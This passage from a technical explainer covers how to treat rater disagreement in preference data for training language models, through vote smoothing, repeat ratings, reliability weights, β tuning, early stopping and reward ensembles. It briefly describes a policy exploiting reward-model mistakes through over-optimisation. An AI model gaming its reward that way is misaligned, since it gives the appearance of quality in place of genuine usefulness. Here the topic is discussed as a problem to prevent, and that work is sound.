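and the best gap is ln(k/(n − k)). Adding one imaginary vote for each answer keeps the gap finite even when the raters agree. Four votes to none then gives a gap of 1.6, while three to one and a single vote both give 0.7. This works like label smoothing that weakens as the number of votes grows. Stored counts also let the developer change the treatment later, which is impossible after a majority vote has replaced them.

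Vote counts don't show whether dissent is accidental, but asking raters the same question twice can help. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In its example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. Repeats can reveal careless raters and unstable judgements, but not two people who consistently read "helpful" in different ways, so that disagreement stays in the data.

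Giving contested comparisons less weight is a weaker safeguard than keeping the raters' disagreement in the labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment* gives a unanimous comparison a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one 0.50. If raters are equally reliable, a three-to-one vote gets 0.59. The method still trains on a single winner for each comparison. In one example, four raters split evenly on two answers about keeping food warm, and the method recorded a win for one of them. The lower weight reduces the comparison's effect on each policy update, but if the model can fit that comparison separately from the others, the score gap between the two answers can still grow without limit.

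The paper also tested these weights without its method for inferring the true preferences. Llama 3's length-corrected win rate was 35.8%, compared with 35.6% for ordinary DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, its win rate was 42.5%, compared with 43.7% for ordinary DPO. Most of the full method's gain therefore came from the inferred labels.

Raising β restores restraint directly, and in the idealised case above it can exactly reverse the effect of keeping only unanimous comparisons. But it cannot recover information about which comparisons were contested, and it also restrains the policy on clear questions. To choose β, a developer can train policies at several values and compare their quality at equal distances from the reference policy, using human judgements not used in training.

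Early stopping limits how much a model memorises individual labels, but it needs a good test set to show when to stop. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on uncorrected single labels favoured a reward model that had fitted noise. A test set with only clear comparisons, however, can't reveal overconfidence on contested ones. Collecting several fresh votes on each test comparison would avoid both problems.

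Reward ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, respond to a different kind of uncertainty. The models disagree most where they have little training data, so using the lowest score can stop a policy from exploiting one model's mistake. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with flipped labels, this method prevented over-optimisation with a much smaller β than a single reward model needed. The ensemble can't correct an error that all its members learned. If one AI model labelled all the training data, every reward model in the ensemble may learn that model's mistakes and agree on them.
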